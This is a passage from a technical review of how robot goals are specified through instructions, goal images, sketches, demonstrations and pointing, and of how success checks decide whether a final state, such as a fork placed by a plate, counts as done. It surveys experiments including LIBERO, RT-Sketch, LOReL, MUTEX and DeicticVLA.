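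In 2002, the psychologists Gergely, Bekkering and Király argued that 14-month-old infants already make this kind of inference. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reviews the experiment and the dispute that followed. An adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw that her hands were free, while others saw her holding a blanket around herself with them. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands tried the forehead, compared with 21% of the others. All of them also used their hands. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the adult seemed to have a reason for using her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were full.

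Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had simply distracted the infants. They repeated both conditions and added two more:

| Adult's hands | Added change | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 10 of 14 |
| Holding the blanket | None | 4 of 14 |
| Holding the blanket | Five minutes of play with the wrapped-up adult first | 11 of 15 |
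| Free | Red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

Once the infants were used to the blanket, they copied the head touch as often as infants did when the adult's hands were free. That is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, because the longer introduction made it even clearer that she could not use her hands. The result with the smiley faces is weaker evidence, because it did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

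Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children and found no significant difference between visible and covered hands, either in a laboratory or at home and in day care. Around half of the children copied the head touch, so they had evidently remembered it. In the laboratory, though, only ten children saw the demonstration with visible hands, too few to exclude a moderate difference. The adults also gave no sign of being cold, so it was less clear to the children why the adults had a blanket.

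Other researchers attribute the original result to posture, because infants lean on their hands when they bend forward and may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the evidence for this has other explanations. Who demonstrates may also matter. Altınok, Király and Gergely, in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, report that 14-month-olds selectively copied the head touch from people who spoke their language. A follow-up with slightly older infants replicated the effect only when the demonstration was on video.

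The infant studies are therefore weak evidence that people draw this inference from an early age. The inference is still reasonable for a robot that can see what constrained the demonstrator. Beisert and colleagues' experiment is also a practical warning that a learner can seem to have judged part of a demonstration irrelevant when it failed to notice that part.

### Features that always occur together

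One way to find out what a learner took from a demonstration is to separate features that appeared together in it. Psychologists have done this with means and outcomes. *What do you focus on?* describes an experiment in which participants watched a puppet take one of two paths to one of two places, such as a house or a tent. The experimenter could then swap the two places, so that participants had to choose between copying the path and copying the outcome.

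In robot recordings, the scene often predicts the task. If every recording with a cabinet in it shows someone opening the cabinet, a policy can learn to open cabinets without using the instruction. The scene predicts the task to varying degrees in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, examined LIBERO's task files and found that eight of the nine scenes in its long tasks are each used for only one task.

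Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how far a policy can get on the scene alone. They trained the same type of policy on LIBERO with and without the instructions:

| Set of ten tasks | What distinguishes the tasks | Success with words | Success without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A different scene for each task | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | The starting arrangement | 97.8% | 90.2% |
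| Long | Nine scenes, one of them shared by two tasks | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | Only the instruction | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Success rates without language are close to the highest the tasks allow. When ten tasks share one scene, a policy that always attempts the same task succeeds 10% of the time. Of the long tasks, eight have their own scene and two share one, so a policy without language can complete the eight and succeed in half of its attempts at the other two, or 90% overall.

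Lian and colleagues express the limit as an inequality. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is. If all tasks are equally common and the picture only identifies the scene, this uncertainty is 3.3 bits for the Goal set, 0.2 bits for the long tasks and zero for the Object set. Where it is zero, we cannot tell from the recordings whether the demonstrator was following the words or doing what people always do in that scene.

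A policy trained with instructions may not use them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 simulated attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, a policy trained on demonstrations paired with instructions. The policy followed the instruction in the Goal scene, where only the words identify the task, but ignored it where the layout predicted the task.

A policy can also learn to associate an instruction with a place instead of an object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six policies on LIBERO tasks in which the robot picks up a named object. They swapped the positions of that object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies almost always went to the spot where the named object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in its new position in only 42 of 200 attempts.

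The policies may have gone to the old spot because they were repeating the scene's original task or because they had linked the object's name to a location. To find out which, the researchers left the scene as it was and asked for a different object. Three of the policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went where the scene's original task had taken them. The other three, π0.5 and two related policies, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes.

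This is the same ambiguity as in State 4. Each object was always in the same place during training, so the recordings fit "pick up this object" and "go to this spot" equally well. The policies mostly learned to go to the spot, while the user presumably meant the object.

In π0.5, information about the object's current position was present but often overridden. The instruction affects this policy's movements both directly and through the parts of the image that match the object's name. When the researchers blocked the path through the image, the policy never reached the moved object. When they blocked the direct path, it reached the object in 64 of 200 attempts, up from 29 under the stricter count they used for this test. Blocking the direct path made almost no difference when every object was in its usual place (the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts), so a test in familiar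 scenes would have missed the problem.

When objects had been moved, strengthening the image path and suppressing the direct path raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. Lian and colleagues instead change the training. They reward a policy for actions from which the instruction can be inferred, but only to the extent that it cannot be inferred from the scene alone. This raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator.

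A success check trained on the same recordings would have the same ambiguity as these policies and might accept any object from the usual spot. New recordings with the objects in different places would address the cause.

### Building a check from demonstrations

In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues point out that when a method takes a demonstration as the goal, the recording specifies the intended procedure as well as the final state. A check can therefore reject a good result because the robot reached it differently. How likely this is depends on which parts of the recording the check uses.

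A designer can keep the goal separate from the movement by training two models on the same demonstrations. The action model describes how to move. The goal model describes the scene at a few key frames, such as the moment after the gripper opens. While the robot follows the action model, it uses the goal model to compare the resulting scene with the key frames and can try again if they don't match.

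A goal model that uses only the final key frame of each of the user's two demonstrations, and measures the fork's angle and its position relative to the plate, would accept State 4 however the robot reached it. Its tolerances would still be guesses, as they are with a few pictures of success. If the model also requires the intermediate key frames, one of which shows the fork above the plate, it rejects a run in which the robot slides the fork around the plate. The intermediate frames are more useful for finding where a failed run went wrong than for defining the goal.

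Another kind of check compares entire videos. A network φ turns each recording into an embedding, and

C(demonstration, run) = done if similarity(φ(run), φ(demonstration)) ≥ θ.

This check can easily reject a correct final state reached by another route, because the movement takes up most of the video and the final state appears only in the last moments. It can also accept a wrong final state. If the gripper misses the fork but the arm completes the usual movement, the run ends in State 3 but may look very much like the demonstration. If a person demonstrated the task by hand, the difference between the hand and the gripper lowers the similarity even for a perfect run.

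Many progress models instead use the time that has passed as a stand-in for progress, as Tan and colleagues did within each stage of a task. In the simplest version, the frame at time t in a recording of length T gets the label

y = t / T,

and a network learns to predict y from the image. The threshold for "done" might again be 0.95.

If the network sees only the current image, the route matters only if it leaves the scene looking unfamiliar. The labels also reflect everything that takes time. Suppose the recording lasts 20 seconds, the fork is in place after 14, and the arm withdraws during the rest. The finished table then starts with a label of 0.70 and reaches 0.95 only when the arm has almost stopped moving. A check trained on such labels may reject State 1 because the arm is somewhere else, even though the fork is in place. Cutting the recording when the gripper opens avoids this error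 but leaves the network with no examples of a finished table after the arm has withdrawn.

Human judgments can replace elapsed time as the basis for the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which people sketch a curve of the reward over a recording instead of labelling every moment. The user could draw a curve that peaks when the fork is in place and stays at that level while the arm withdraws. Other methods learn from comparisons between two states or recordings. These are easier to collect, but the designer must still choose the threshold.

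Some progress models use the earlier frames of a run as well as the current image. This makes them more likely to penalise an unfamiliar route, but the earlier frames are sometimes needed to tell whether the robot reached the goal. For example, a soup looks the same in the final image whether or not the robot stirred in salt. The user may not care how the salt got in, but only the earlier frames show that it did.

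## Experiments that give the same task in different forms

Success rates with goal images in one experiment and with instructions in another are hard to compare, because the robots and tasks usually differ too. Several studies therefore keep the task the same and try to change only the form of the goal, but something else tends to change with it, such as the training for each form or the way the researchers measure success.

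### Words, photographs and sketches

*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) compared three policies on a real robot, all trained on about 80,000 recordings of kitchen and office tasks. The first policy, RT-1, received an instruction, the second a goal image, and the third a line sketch of the finished scene. To get a sketch for every recording, the researchers drew 500 by hand and used them to train a network that turned the last frame of each recording into a sketch.

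The experiments covered six skills, with 15 scenes for each, and in each scene every policy started from the same arrangement of objects. Placement error was the distance, in camera pixels, between the object's centre in the robot's result and its centre in a photograph of the desired result. Another measure was the number of runs with excessive retrying, where the robot kept grasping and placing objects to improve the match. Retrying sometimes undid the robot's progress or knocked things off the table.

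| Test | Error in pixels: words, image, sketch | Excessive retrying: words, image, sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43, 3.89, 3.49 | 0%, 33%, 6% |
| Close a drawer | 2.69, 3.71, 3.02 | 0%, 7%, 0% |
| Stand a can or bottle upright | 7.84, 4.18, 5.08 | 6%, 27%, 0% |
| Move near, with extra objects | Not tested, 7.95, 4.78 | Not tested, 67%, 13% |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar wording | 8.03, not tested, 4.45 | 40%, not tested, 13% |

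The language policy had the smallest error at closing a drawer, perhaps because a closed drawer can only be in one position. The word "near" allows many positions, but the researchers measured the error from the one shown in the photograph. Part of the 5.43-pixel error may therefore come from results that satisfied the instruction.

In another test, the researchers added five to nine items to the scenes in which the robot had to move one object near another. The image policy's error doubled, and it often picked up and put down the wrong object. It retried excessively in 10 of 15 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for the sketch policy. The goal images came from the existing set of scenes, so they presumably didn't show the added items. To match those images exactly, a robot would have had to clear the items away. The sketches didn't show the added items either, but the sketch policy had learned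 from drawings that leave things out, including the robot's arm.

This result supports the view that photographs fix too much, but the two policies also differed in their training. The sketch policy learned from line sketches, coloured sketches, edge outlines and the original photographs. That variety might have made it less sensitive to clutter, whatever the form of the goal. Training an image policy on photographs altered in similar ways would have tested this.

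The test of ambiguous wording also included unfamiliar wording. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" on a table with several oranges. Others used wording that RT-1 had not learned, such as "move left apple near orange", which is more specific, or "complete the rainbow". RT-1 often tried to pick up an object mentioned in the instruction and then got no further. If ambiguity had been the only problem, the robot should have finished the task with the wrong orange. The gap between 8.03 and 4.45 pixels therefore reflects RT-1's limited vocabulary as well as the ambiguity of the instructions.

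Sketches in the main tests required the same preparation as a goal image, because a person traced them over a photograph of the finished scene. Sundaresan and colleagues also tried freehand sketches, drawn on a blank canvas beside the photograph. In five trials of moving one object near another, the error was 7.21 pixels for freehand sketches, 3.49 for traced sketches and 5.43 for words.

### A can in the right place but on its side

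The task of standing a can or bottle upright shows how much such a comparison depends on how success is measured. The image policy had the smallest placement error on this task and the language policy had the largest. But both visual policies tended to put the can in the right place without turning it upright, while the language policy stood it up, usually in the wrong place.

Placement error measures only where the can is, so as a success check it would wrongly accept a can lying on its side in the right place. It would also wrongly reject an upright can elsewhere when the user asked only for the can to be upright, since that instruction leaves its place open.

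The goal image showed the can standing, so an unspecified orientation doesn't explain why the visual policies failed to set it upright. They also managed to knock cans over when the goal image or sketch showed one on its side. The experiment doesn't show why they failed to stand cans up, but it shows that a policy can fail to produce a feature that its goal specifies.

The problem showed up in ratings by 62 people who did not know the system. They watched videos of the runs, and 8 to 12 of them rated each skill from 1 to 7. They were shown the written task when rating whether the robot had achieved the goal in meaning, and the visual goal when rating whether it had achieved the goal in space. On the upright task, the sketch policy scored very poorly for meaning but better for space.

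The raters therefore judged the same runs against two forms of the goal, which is close to a direct comparison of success checks. But the two questions were also about different things, and an average rating doesn't show which results a person would have accepted.

An annotator measured placement error in the frame where the scene best matched the goal, not in the last frame. A robot that placed the object well and then pushed it away while retrying therefore kept its good score. The image policy retried most, so its final states may have been worse than the table suggests.

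### A trained classifier and an untrained distance

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, compared goals in words with goal images by changing the score that a robot tried to maximise. Their language score, LOReL, is a classifier

R(s₀, s, ℓ),

which takes the first image s₀, the current image s and the instruction ℓ. It estimates the probability that the change from s₀ to s fulfils ℓ.

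The training data were recordings of robots, many of which were moving aimlessly, and each recording came with a description of what happened. For a recording with T steps, a positive example consists of any frame from the first αT steps, any frame from the last αT steps, and the recording's own description. A larger α gives more examples but includes more frames from before the task was finished.

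One kind of negative example pairs the description with the first and last frames of a recording that has a different description. Some of these labels are wrong, because two descriptions can refer to the same task. The other kind keeps the right recording but swaps its first and last frames, so a drawer that opened now appears to close. Without such examples, a classifier might give a high score whenever a drawer is in view.

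Nair and colleagues measured the effect of the swapped examples on a real robot arm, with ten trials per task. Leaving them out reduced success at opening the left drawer from 90% to 30%, and at moving a stapler from 50% to 0%. Success at reaching towards a marker or a cabinet did not change.

Because it compares two images, the classifier can reject a result that was already true at the start, and it can judge an open-ended instruction such as "move right". But like Lee and colleagues' altered instructions, its negative examples would not train it to treat a fork 25 cm from the plate as too far.

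The comparison with goal images used six simulated tasks with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. In every case, the robot predicted the results of possible actions and chose the actions with the best score. With the classifier, it succeeded in 56% of trials. With pixel distance to a goal image, it did about as well as a robot moving at random, because it matched the position of the arm and ignored the objects. LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity, was about 30% worse than the classifier.

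This is weak evidence that words are better than pictures. The classifier had learned from 50,000 labelled episodes in the same simulator, while pixel distance had learned from none, and LPIPS had learned general visual similarity instead of these tasks. The classifier also used the starting image, which the two distances did not. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same episodes but given a goal image instead of an instruction. Xie and colleagues' classifier, which learned from five pictures of success, shows that a goal given in pictures need not depend on the arm's position.

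Two other methods in the experiment used the same instructions and recordings as the classifier. One imitated the recorded actions, and its success rate was more than 25% below the classifier's. The other used reinforcement learning and hardly learned the tasks. The results therefore varied widely even among methods that received the goal in words.

Newer systems can avoid this training. *InSight* (2026) describes a robot that learns new skills from its own successful attempts. To judge each attempt, the system prompts a general vision-language model with the scene before, the scene after and the task in words, the same three inputs that Nair and colleagues used. A similar prompt could replace the written task with a goal image, so that the two forms could be compared without a difference in training.

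### Four forms of goal for the same ranking

Of the older experiments, the one Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) report in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* comes closest to comparing success checks. They gave each goal as a photograph from the same scene, a picture from the internet, a drawing or a sentence, and ranked frames from recorded attempts by how well each matched the goal. No robot had to act on the ranking, so its quality did not depend on how well a robot could move.

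The method compares changes instead of single images. For a picture of an open microwave, the user also supplies one of a closed microwave. The difference between their embeddings represents opening. The method computes the same kind of difference between the current frame of an attempt and its first frame, and measures how similar the two differences are:

score = similarity(φ(current) − φ(first), φ(goal) − φ(goal's start)).

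This should help when the user's microwave looks different from the robot's, because many of the features that distinguish the two kitchens appear in both images of each pair and may cancel out.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen, on tasks such as opening a microwave and turning a knob. The results below are for CLIP, a network trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. They show how many of the 25 highest-ranked frames really met the goal, averaged over the tasks:

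| Form of the goal | Frames from attempts at one task | Frames from attempts at all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph from the same scene | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Pictures from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Words | 9.8% | 0% |

Picking frames at random from attempts at one task would score 11.4%, so the sentences did not help in this check. Photographs from the same scene did much better than other pictures, which suggests that incidental details can help. When the goal image and the frame share a camera angle and background, more of the remaining difference comes from the task.

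The averages conceal large differences between tasks. With drawings, the score was 98% for one cabinet door and zero for another. The choice of network also mattered in a separate test on home videos of people opening things. When the goal came from another real video, ResNet, an older image network, found correct frames 90% of the time, compared with 47% for CLIP. When the goal came from computer-generated images, ResNet fell to 52% and CLIP scored 49%.

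The poor result for words reflects how CLIP matched sentences to images, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Harrison and colleagues found with TOPReward that more recent vision-language models can judge whole recordings from an instruction. The fairest update to the table would give one current model the task in all four forms.

The main score also uses only the 25 best frames, so it shows whether a success check with a very strict threshold would wrongly accept failures, but not how many successes it would miss. A photograph could score 100% if those 25 frames were almost identical to it, even if every other success ranked below the failures. For the fork, the 25 frames might all have the mug and arm where the photograph shows them.

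Cui and colleagues partly addressed this with a second measure, which covers every frame and compares the scores with an ideal that gives every success the same score and every failure zero. Same-scene photographs again did better than internet pictures and drawings. But the method suits only tasks that visibly change an object, such as opening a door. It does not suit tasks defined by position, so it would probably not have distinguished between a fork 4 cm from the plate and one 25 cm away. The researchers also warn that the arm often had to be out of view.

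### How training changes the ranking

In *MUTEX*, Shah, Martín-Martín and Zhu (2023) specified the same tasks through written goals, written instructions, speech, goal images and videos. They first trained a separate policy for each form, then one policy on all the forms together. When they tested the joint policy, they gave it each goal in a single form.

| Form of the goal | Simulation: separate, joint | Real robot: separate, joint |
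|---|---|---|
| Written goal | 41.7%, 50.1% | 52%, 64% |
| Written instructions | 39.9%, 53.0% | 48%, 58% |
| Goal image | 58.7%, 61.6% | 42%, 62% |
| Video | 62.0%, 63.2% | 52%, 64% |

In simulation, the separate image policy scored 17 percentage points higher than the one for written goals. On the real robot, it scored 10 points lower. Each real-robot result comes from 50 trials, so the 10-point gap is only five trials and could easily be chance. The videos also differed, showing a robot in simulation and a human hand in the real tests.

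On the real robot, joint training raised success from 52% to 64% with written goals and from 42% to 62% with goal images, although the test goals contained no more information than before. Much of the original difference between the two must therefore have come from how well each policy had learned to use its goal. The robot did the wrong task in 85 of 240 trials with separate training and in 40 with joint training.

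A policy's earlier training can also make one form look useless. *GIFT* (2026) reports that adding goal images improved the performance of CogACT, a policy that had already learned to follow instructions. With the images but no words, its success fell to zero on both grasping and stacking. This shows that the policy depended on receiving words. Goal images alone work for other robots, so a picture may still be able to specify those tasks.

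The scene can also affect the scores. Shah and colleagues based their simulated tasks on LIBERO, where Lian and colleagues' policy completed many tasks without any instruction. A comparison of forms should therefore include a policy that receives no goal, because tasks it can complete provide little evidence of how well any form specifies the goal.

### Trials with GPT-6 Astra

General-purpose models can now control robots from several forms of goal without training on the particular task. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used camera images to choose each movement of a real arm. For two tasks, it also received a picture of the desired result. It succeeded in all three trials of each, arranging blocks into a T in one task and four pieces of fruit in the other.

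The researchers scored no trials of these tasks without the picture. They saw closer matches with it, but only in informal comparisons. Three successes are also limited evidence, because a robot that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed in all three trials about once in every 16 sets.

The instruction also listed the features of the picture that the robot had to match, which were relative position and spacing, plus colour for the blocks and kind for the fruit. It left open the arm's pose, the lighting and the arrangement's exact place on the table. The trials therefore tested a picture whose relevant features the user had named, which is much easier to interpret than a photograph alone.

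Cheng and colleagues did compare results with and without video. After receiving frames of a person doing the task, GPT-6 Astra picked up a towel in two of three trials and a notebook in two of three. Without the frames, it failed all three trials with each object. But the instruction named the result in both conditions, so the video mainly helped the robot find a way to reach it. Their prompts also include a version that describes the towel grasp in words, but they don't report a separate score for it, so words and video can't be compared directly.

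Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, also used GPT-6 Astra and tested all three forms, but gave each task in only one of them. In their main tests, the robot succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with goal images, 19 of 20 with language and 16 of 20 with videos. These totals can't be used to rank the forms because the tasks differed. The image tasks involved stacking blocks, whereas the video tasks included folding a towel with two arms, and two of the four failures with video came from the harder way of folding it.

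Their results make a better comparison possible. The robot had little trouble with ordinary pick-and-place tasks, whereas many of the earlier policies failed at them even with a clear goal. If execution rarely fails, a difference in results between forms is more likely to come from what the goal specified. Before each task, another agent also writes a definition that includes the criteria for completion. Researchers could give the same task in words, as an image and as a video, and see which features the agent includes in the criteria.

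The few recent experiments that vary the form of the task still mostly score the robot's performance rather than a check of whether it succeeded. Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring such a check when they tested their planner's stop signal with both goal images and text, but their test included few failures for the signal to reject.

### Measuring which final states a check accepts

A policy's success rate is not enough to determine which states a success check accepts, because the policy may never produce the states that the check would misjudge. For example, a policy trained on careful demonstrations might never leave the fork 25 cm from the plate, so its success rate would not show whether the check accepts that placement.

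Tests of success checks include failed attempts, but they usually present the goal in only one form. Chen tested RoboJev with written instructions. The judge in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) instead receives a picture in which a red box marks the object the robot should pick up, followed by eight images of the attempt. The prompt explains in words what counts as picking it up. Comparing the two judges' scores would not isolate the effect of the goal's form, because the models, robots and tasks also differ.

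A direct experiment could use the table and would not need a robot. Several people would first write down exactly which final states they would accept. Each would then give the goal as an ordinary instruction, as a single photograph, as five photographs of different successes and as a recorded demonstration. They would do this before seeing the test scenes, so they could not adapt the goals to those scenes.

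The researchers would arrange the test scenes by hand, varying the fork's side, distance and angle independently of the plate, mug and arm. A trained policy would rarely produce scenes with a straight fork that is too far away, or a perfect setting with the plate in an unusual place. Each person would judge every scene as done or not done. If two people gave the same instruction but disagreed about a scene, the researchers should keep both verdicts instead of taking a majority vote.

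One vision-language model would then judge the same camera images under each form of the goal. It should have no extra training on any form, or the same amount on each. It should also judge the images without a goal, to show how often it can guess what the user wants from the scene alone, such as a table with a plate and a fork on it.

Some scenes should differ in just one feature. The researchers could start with a setting that passes the check, move the fork outwards 1 cm at a time, and record where the result changes. This would measure the tolerance for distance under each form of the task. Moving only the mug would show whether its position was part of the goal being checked.

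Accuracy alone would be a poor basis for comparison, because one form might make the model stricter overall. The researchers could use separate scenes to set a threshold for each form at which the check rejects 10% of acceptable scenes, then compare how many unacceptable scenes it accepts with each form. If each form were tested on different scenes, distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 20% one would take about 200 unacceptable scenes per form. Testing every form on the same scenes would probably require fewer.

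## Combining words, pictures and demonstrations

Each form of goal can settle features that another leaves open, which is a reason to give the robot two of them, such as the fork instruction and the photograph. Whether this helps depends on how the check combines them. The check can compare the final state with each form separately and then combine the two results, or it can use one form to determine which parts of the other matter.

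### Requiring both checks to pass

If a combined check answers done only when both separate checks do, its accepted set is the overlap of theirs:

A_both = A_words ∩ A_picture.

The overlap contains no state that either check rejects. Requiring both can therefore remove wrong acceptances, but it keeps every wrong rejection that either check makes. The table applies this to the sentence and to the pixel comparison with a threshold of 30:

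| State | Words | Photograph | Both required | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Done | Not done | Not done | Done |
| 2 | Done | Done | Done | Not done |
| 3 | Not done | Done | Not done | Not done |
| 4 | Done | Not done | Not done | Done |

The combined check accepts only State 2, which the user rejects. Using the words alone gave one error, and adding the photograph raised this to three. A different threshold would not make the photograph useful, because the combination does best at a threshold of 826 or above, where the photograph check accepts all four states and the combined check gives the same answers as the words alone.

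Accepting a state that passes either check can remove wrong rejections, but it keeps every wrong acceptance, and here it accepts all four states.

Requiring a state to pass both checks works well when neither check rejects anything the user would accept. Suppose the second check tests only whether the fork points away from the diner, within 15 degrees. Together with the sentence, it accepts States 1 and 4 and rejects the other two. A straight fork 25 cm from the plate would still pass, but the second check adds no new errors. The photograph check does add errors, because it also fixes the plate and the arm.

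### Using the words to interpret the picture

The fork sentence names two objects and makes the plate the reference point for the fork. A designer can build this into a comparison that finds the fork and plate in both images, ignores everything else, shifts one image until the plates coincide, and counts the pixels that still differ.

| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
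| Whole picture | 826 | 20 | 20 | 246 |
| Fork only | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fork and plate, aligned on the plate | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Any threshold below 20 now gives the correct result for all four states. Aligning the images removes the movement that the fork and plate share in State 4.

The sentence does not mention the fork's angle, but the check enforces the angle in the photograph because the fork is one of the named objects. That suits this user, but someone who didn't mind a crosswise fork could supply the same sentence and photograph, and the check would reject some results they would accept. The designer has to decide whether naming an object fixes only the stated relation or everything visible about the object.

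The tolerance is also still missing. A fork 2 cm from the rim is acceptable, but it scores 20, the same as States 2 and 3. Measuring the distance in centimetres would distinguish 2 cm from 25 cm but would not set a limit, and neither the sentence nor the photograph contains one. The limit has to come from another source, such as a number in the instruction, more pictures of success or an answer from the user.

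### Using the words to select features of a demonstration

Words can narrow down a demonstration in the same way. The first recording of the fork task left 60 possible goals. If the instruction rules out the mug's place and the arm's pose, 14 remain:

| State | Goals that accept it, demonstration alone | Goals that accept it, with the instruction | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 60 | 14 of 14 | Done |
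| 2 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 14 | Not done |
| 3 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 14 | Not done |
| 4 | 14 of 60 | 3 of 14 | Done |

Only State 4 remains in doubt, because the goals may still specify where the fork or plate lies on the table. If the instruction also rules out goals that specify those positions, three goals remain, all of which classify the four states correctly. Without an instruction, reaching this result took a second demonstration.

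In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model make this selection. The user describes the task, and GPT-4 decides whether each type of object and each colour matters. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) phrases the question as "What features in the scene matter for the task?" Software then blanks out the rest of the image, and a policy learns from demonstrations using only what remains, without receiving the user's words.

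In 13 simulated tasks, policies trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than policies that received the whole image and the instruction. Eighteen people also selected the features by hand. This took much longer than the automatic method, and the resulting policies were no better. In another test, the training scenes contained either a tomato or an apple, and the robot later had to respond to "Bring me a fruit" when both were present. The policy could handle the new request because the language model identified which objects counted as fruit.

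For the fork, this method would remove the mug but not align the images on the plate. Relative position distinguishes State 4 from a misplaced fork, and Peng and colleagues note that it is hard to express in their lists of features.

### Penalising attention to irrelevant features

A language model may also rule out something that matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, therefore used its selection as a penalty during training instead of deleting features. Their robot carried a mug past a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers described the scene: twelve for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o marked each number as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. The penalty at each state is

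L = Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

Here r is the reward the robot is learning, ℓ is the instruction and s is the state. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise added to its jth number, and m_j is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 if it is not. The penalty grows when changing an irrelevant number changes the reward, so it pushes the robot to treat that number as an open feature. If the demonstrations provide strong evidence that the number matters after all, the robot can still use it despite the penalty.

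The simulated users had preferences about five features, such as the distance to the laptop. A user could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one that ignores all five. Hwang and colleagues tested a learned reward by counting how often it favoured the route the user preferred from a pair. A model that received the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to do as well as theirs. Deleting the features that GPT-4o had marked irrelevant worked poorly, probably because some of them did matter.

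The demonstration can also clarify the words. "Stay away" does not identify what to avoid, but the demonstrator's route may bend around the laptop. The researchers gave GPT-5 the demonstrated route and the shortest route between the same two points, and asked it to complete the instruction in a way that explained the difference between the routes. GPT-5 found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time across six preferences.

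| Instruction | Features marked relevant that really were | Relevant features found |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified from the demonstration | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification mostly removed irrelevant features, but it also removed a few relevant ones. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the features the model kept were irrelevant.

These experiments concern routes, and the learned reward only ranks them, so a success check for the fork would still need a threshold. The selection also keeps the coordinates of the hand and the laptop but doesn't specify that the distance between them matters, so the robot has to learn that from the demonstrations. If the plate never moved in the recordings of the fork task, the doubt about State 4 would remain.

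Users can also correct the selection after watching the robot. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model responds to a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding the distance to the laptop as a feature, widening this to all electronic devices, and dropping features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts. In seven simulated scenarios, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

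The method does not use information about how much a correction asks for. If the user asks the robot to stay "even further away" from the laptop, the method identifies the laptop as relevant but does not use "even further". It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones. A user who wants the fork on the left for no obvious reason would have to say so.

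### Pointing at what the words mean

A user who finds an object hard to describe can point at it. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) lets users tap objects in the robot's camera image on a tablet. A segmentation model turns each tap into an outline and tracks the object as it moves. The outline can mark the object to move, the place to put it, or a reference object, as in "the tea next to this". The same policy accepts words alone, words with taps, or taps alone.

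The researchers tested this policy on a real arm, along with another that they had trained only on words:

| Task | Words, policy trained only on words | Words | Words and pointing | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block, familiar instructions | 17 of 24 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Pick up a block, new colours or positions | 3 of 16 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| Put a block in one of several bowls, familiar instructions | 12 of 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
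| The same, counting the bowls from the other end | 1 of 15 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Put away a toy of an unfamiliar kind | 4 of 12 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

Pointing helped most when the instruction contained something the policy had not learned. With familiar instructions, the policy trained only on words did better than the combined policy did with pointing. The low scores for words therefore reflect gaps in what the policies had learned as well as ambiguity in the words, since "the second bowl from the left" identifies a single bowl.

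A policy can fail to use a mark that the user provides. In simulated scenes with eight identical bowls, three of the four ways of showing the marks to the policy raised success by less than 6 points, because the robot still often chose the wrong bowl. The fourth, drawing a red box around the marked object, raised success by 16 points when the user also gave words and by 11 without them.

In the table example, tapping the fork and the plate would identify the objects the user meant, but it would leave the fork's distance and angle as open as the sentence does. If the outline follows the plate when it moves, it also provides the reference point needed to align the images for a check. Clicking on a destination, as Ebert and colleagues' users did, would instead fix a place on the table.

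### Drawing the goal from the instruction

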